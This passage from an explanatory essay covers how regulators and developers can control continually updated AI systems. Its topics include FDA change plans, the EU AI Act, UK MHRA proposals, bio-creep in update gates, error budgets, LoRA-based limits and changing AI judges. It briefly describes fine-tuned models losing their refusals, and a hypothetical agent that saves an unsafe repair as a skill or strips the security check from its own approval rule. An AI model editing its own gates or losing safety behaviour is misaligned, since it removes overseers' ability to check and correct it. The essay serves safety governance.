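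Caption Guidance has one narrow task, so its maker can list the likely changes. This is harder for the maker of a device built on a general language model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA recognises that such a device can change through its model, prompts, guardrails or user interface. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

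The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device would first take a broad benchmark of clinical knowledge and safety, then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The comparison is weak for updates, because doctors change gradually and one at a time, while an update can change every copy of a device overnight. The device might therefore have to qualify again. The discussion paper sets no new requirements, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and formal guidance is still to come.

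### Planned changes in EU and UK rules

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separate from its rules on when a general-purpose model counts as new. Providers must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before release and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description, including the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

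The main difference from the American system is that the FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, while providers carry out the assessment themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring. A system may therefore be released without anyone outside the company examining the plan.

The Act also doesn't specify how precise the description must be. If Tern were a high-risk system, "Tern will learn from accepted suggestions" would describe the procedure but not the resulting behaviour. The exception covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance". This suggests that the company would also have to state the range of results it expects, which is harder than describing the procedure when a system learns from its users.

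British law does not yet provide for formal change plans. An independent commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published recommendations on medical AI in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's proposal for staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation through its record in use, and monitoring would continue while the device was in service.

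The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that the current framework makes it hard to update models promptly, and it recommends ways to manage and authorise changes in advance (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government will respond separately (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). In October, American and British regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, 2026).

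MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of regulators, clinicians and companies at a workshop in February 2026, and is not official policy. Participants considered a language model that summarises patients' notes. They thought a plan could probably cover small changes to its prompts, provided the maker documented them and performance stayed within agreed limits. They thought a new version of the underlying model would usually need a fresh assessment.

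That is a sensible starting point, but the kind of change is a poor guide to its effect. One line in Tern's instructions could cause more unwanted deletions than a new checkpoint would. The participants also concluded that the technical change alone can't show how significant an update is.

They thought a plan should exclude any change the maker can't monitor adequately. By that standard, Tern's plan couldn't cover private notes that nobody at the company may read. They also wanted plans to specify when the maker would roll back a change and how it would tell users. Removing the AI entirely may be unrealistic once a hospital has reorganised its staff and routines around the software.

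### Small losses that add up

An update gate has to tolerate some noise. If it required every update to score at least as well as the last version, it would reject nearly half of the updates that changed nothing, purely by chance. But small allowed losses can add up. Suppose Tern asks before 99% of deletions, and the gate accepts any update that scores at most 0.5 percentage points worse than the last version. Twenty updates in a row could each lose 0.5 points and pass, and Tern would then ask before only 89% of deletions.

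If updates were as likely to help as to harm, the gains would cancel most of the losses. The losses add up when something keeps pushing the updates in the same direction, such as nightly training that rewards speed.

A new drug can win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and the next trial may then use it as the standard for comparison. Approved drugs can gradually get worse this way, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied the same problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021) by simulating automatic policies that approve or reject a series of updates to a medical algorithm.

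Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. The researchers also designed two policies with guarantees, one limiting the number of bad approvals and the other their share of all approvals. Both controlled bad approvals without greatly reducing the number of useful updates approved. However, the guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, which is seldom true of a product in use.

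A simpler remedy is to compare every update with the same fixed reference. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose measuring each update's effect on a particular risk as

Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*\*, *E*\*).

Here *S*ₜ is the system before the update and *S*ₜ₊₁ the system after it, while the evaluator *J*\* and the test environment *E*\* stay the same. The formula compares neighbouring versions, so a limit on each Δ*r* alone would still allow bio-creep. The gate should limit the sum of these differences, which equals the risk of the newest version minus the risk of the original because the intermediate versions cancel out.

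If Tern may never be more than 2 points worse than the version the testers examined, it has to ask before at least 97% of deletions after any number of updates, measurement error aside. The larger margin also takes fewer tasks to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 97%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the testers would need about 600 tasks for each version, compared with about 6,100 for a fall to 98.5%.

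American law also uses a fixed reference when one medical device is compared with another. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker of the new device has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one since changed under the plan.

A fixed reference doesn't protect improvements. If Tern learned to ask before 99.8% of deletions, it could slip back to 97% and still pass. To prevent this, the gate could also compare each candidate with the best version so far.

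### Mistakes by a gate in constant use

Even with a good reference, a gate sometimes approves a bad update by chance, and these mistakes add up too. If a developer produces a candidate every five hours, as Cursor can, the gate must check about 1,750 a year. Suppose 2% of them, or 35, are harmful, and the gate misses 5% of those. An average of 1.75 harmful updates would then reach users each year, and the chance of at least one would be 83%.

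The developer can make the gate stricter by running more tests. Suppose a good version of Tern deletes without asking in 0.1% of tasks and a harmful one does so in 1%. The table compares three gates.

| Failures allowed | Harmful updates missed | Good updates wrongly rejected | Harmful updates approved per year | Test tasks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 630 tasks | 5% | 3% | 1.75 | 1.1 million |
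| 3 in 1,170 tasks | 0.3% | 3% | 0.1 | 2.0 million |
| 4 in 1,940 tasks | 0.003% | 5% | 0.001 | 3.4 million |

The strictest gate uses an error budget. The developer limits its total chance of approving a harmful update to 5% a year and divides this equally among the 1,750 candidates, which gives each about 0.003%. The 5% limit holds even if every candidate is harmful, because the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

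A sequential test can use fewer tasks by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. The developer can use the auditor's running score, which jumps with each unrequested deletion and falls slightly whenever Tern asks, as a gate. Rejecting a candidate when the score goes above 33 and approving it when the score drops below about 1/350 gives roughly the same error rates as the gate that allows 3 failures. A candidate with no failures passes after about 650 tasks instead of 1,170. If a candidate fails twice in the first 100 tasks, the developer can reject it immediately.

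The approval gate takes computing time and, at a 3% error rate, would wrongly reject about 50 good updates a year. The risk budget is also harder to keep to if it has no end date. To limit the total risk over all future updates to 5%, the developer has to give later candidates smaller and smaller shares of the budget and therefore test them for longer. Feng and colleagues drew on alpha-investing, a method in which successful decisions earn back part of the budget.

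Releasing less often doesn't help much by itself. If the developer combined a week of changes into one candidate, about half of the candidates would contain something harmful, and a gate that missed 5% of these would still approve about 1.3 harmful candidates a year. With the same testing effort, the developer could run more than 30 times as many tasks on each candidate. But a rejection would discard a week of learning, and the user feedback behind each update would be older.

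All these figures assume that the harm shows up in the test tasks. If the gate tests only deletions, an update that makes Tern reveal passwords will pass every time, however many deletion tasks the developer adds. The 5% miss rate is also an average, so the gate may always miss one kind of harm. Training can then keep producing that harm until somebody adds a test for it.

### Updates that are unsafe in combination

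Participants in the UK workshop strongly agreed that updates which are insignificant on their own can together change a device's risks. For example, they said, small adjustments to how a program words its results or fits into a clinic's routine could gradually make clinicians rely less on their own judgement. They wanted plans to track cumulative change and to state when it requires a new assessment. These were expert opinions, which the participants did not test experimentally.

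Updates that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, even without gradual decline. Suppose one update lets Tern delete files without asking, as long as the customer's system has a backup policy. Another saves storage by leaving folders over one gigabyte out of the backups. With both, Tern deletes large folders permanently without asking.

The company can catch this problem by adding updates one at a time and testing the whole system after each, provided the tests include large folders. It will miss the problem if two teams test their updates separately on the old version and then release both. Twenty updates form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so the company can't test them all. It needs only 20 rounds of tests if each candidate already contains everything approved before it. But if it later removes the fifth update and keeps the other 19, users get a combination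 that nobody has tested.

Merging models raises the same problem. Some developers combine the weights of several models into one, and Gong and colleagues point out that the models' safety-related properties can then interact. The merged model therefore needs its own tests, even if the original models have already been tested.

### Limits on the change itself

Developers can use a gate to check an update after training, and they can also limit what the update is able to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several ways to set such limits and acknowledges that none is fully developed.

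A drift bound requires the deployed system to stay within a measured distance of the version the evaluators tested, and triggers a new evaluation if it goes further. Developers already use something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward,

reward − *β* × distance from the original model,

where the distance compares the two models' probabilities for each next word and *β* sets how heavily it counts. This works as a training aid. As a condition for release it is much weaker, because an average distance can't tell harmless changes from harmful ones. Nobody appears to have shown that a particular limit keeps a commercial language model safe.

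Another proposal is to separate a stable part, which contains the safety behaviour, from an adaptable part that learns. Researchers have tested versions of this, including LoRA, on language models. LoRA freezes the original weights, *W*, and trains an addition, *BA*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Because the model's behaviour depends on the sum, Guo and colleagues' Llama could lose many of its refusals even though its original weights hadn't changed.

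Safe LoRA is meant to preserve a model's safe behaviour when the model is updated. It compares the model's weights before and after safety training to find the direction in which they moved, then removes the parts of a new update that conflict with that direction. Gong and colleagues list this and several other defences tried under different assumptions. They consider it an open question whether such protection lasts through a long series of different updates. An assistant that learns every night would need protection that does.

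LoRA additions are also reversible, since removing *BA* leaves exactly *W*. In robotics, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from changing a robot's main weights to adding small, reversible modules. The paper proposes that each update should first pass a check in a world model, a learned simulation of how the robot and its surroundings behave. A robot could then try a new way of walking in simulation before using it around people.

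The survey also identifies a serious gap in existing systems, which don't explicitly prevent updates from weakening safety-critical abilities, such as stopping when a person steps in the way. The proposed check bases the set of permitted updates on the robot's current state, which would allow bio-creep unless a fixed safety limit also applies. The survey's formal framework does include such a limit. These results and proposals are for robots. With language models, developers can already remove an adapter easily, but any notes the model saved while using it will remain.

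The Initiative presents checks on a model's internal mechanisms as more promising. A developer would identify the internal features that produce refusals and check after each update that they still work. If there were 50 such features, the check could be quick enough to run on every update. It might also reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

Research on language models gives reasons for caution. Gong and colleagues cite work which found that interacting, partly redundant features underlie refusals, and that switching some of them off made a model comply with unsafe requests. Because of this redundancy, losing one feature may do no harm, but a check that covers only some features may miss damage to the rest. Guo and colleagues' updated models seemed to have lost only the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, so a check of the recognition features would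 have passed them. These studies examined fixed models or compared a few versions, and the Initiative acknowledges that there are no mature methods for tracking features through continual learning.

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For Tern, the main claim might be that customers rarely lose files they wanted to keep. That claim would rest on the deletion test, the limit of 2 points below the original version, and the recoverable folder. Each would need its own evidence, and the company would have to revise the argument if any of that evidence changed.

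Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a partly automatic way to do this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), based on methods from self-driving cars. Measurements from the system feed into the argument, so a bad result can be traced to the claims it undermines. They demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about a model's hacking abilities, so it hasn't yet been tested on a language model that learns in use. Software could update the failure rate in Tern's safety case every night. But if the company gave Tern a tool that emptied the recoverable folder, somebody would have to notice that one of the argument's assumptions was no longer true.

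### Evaluators that change too

A fixed reference requires an evaluator that stays the same, but developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, and they update the judges too. Suppose a judge flags unsafe behaviour in 4% of Tern's sessions in March, and a newer judge flags it in 3% in September. The company might report an improvement. The table shows possible results of having both judges score both versions.

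| Version of Tern | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4% | 2% |
| September | 6% | 3% |

Measured by either judge, unsafe behaviour has become 50% more common. The reported improvement came entirely from the change of judge. Gong and colleagues recommend running the old and new evaluators together for a time so that their results can be compared in this way. This may be impossible if the company rents the old judge from a developer that retires old snapshots.

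Keeping the same judge forever also causes problems. If it rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions, it will favour the same unsafe shortcuts in every round. The UK workshop's participants added that a judge may share blind spots with the system it evaluates. Test sets can also become outdated. Another of the participants' cases was Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases. As it covers more genes, a fixed test set will represent less of its work. But if the maker changes the test set, it also changes the reference point it agreed with the regulator. It could avoid a sudden break by running both sets for a while, as with the judges.

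The problem is worse if a system can revise its own approval process. Gong and colleagues describe an agent that saves an unsafe repair as a reusable skill, which affects later tasks that use the skill. If the agent instead removed the security check from its rule for saving skills, many later updates could be unsafe. A plan for such a system should therefore prevent it from editing the approval gate, its tests or its thresholds.

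People who evaluate a system also change. Clinicians can edit the patient summaries in the workshop's language-model case, but participants worried that they would check less carefully as they came to trust the model. The maker could watch for shorter review times or less feedback, although either could mean the summaries had improved. A more direct test would be to insert known mistakes into practice records every few months and count how many the clinicians find.
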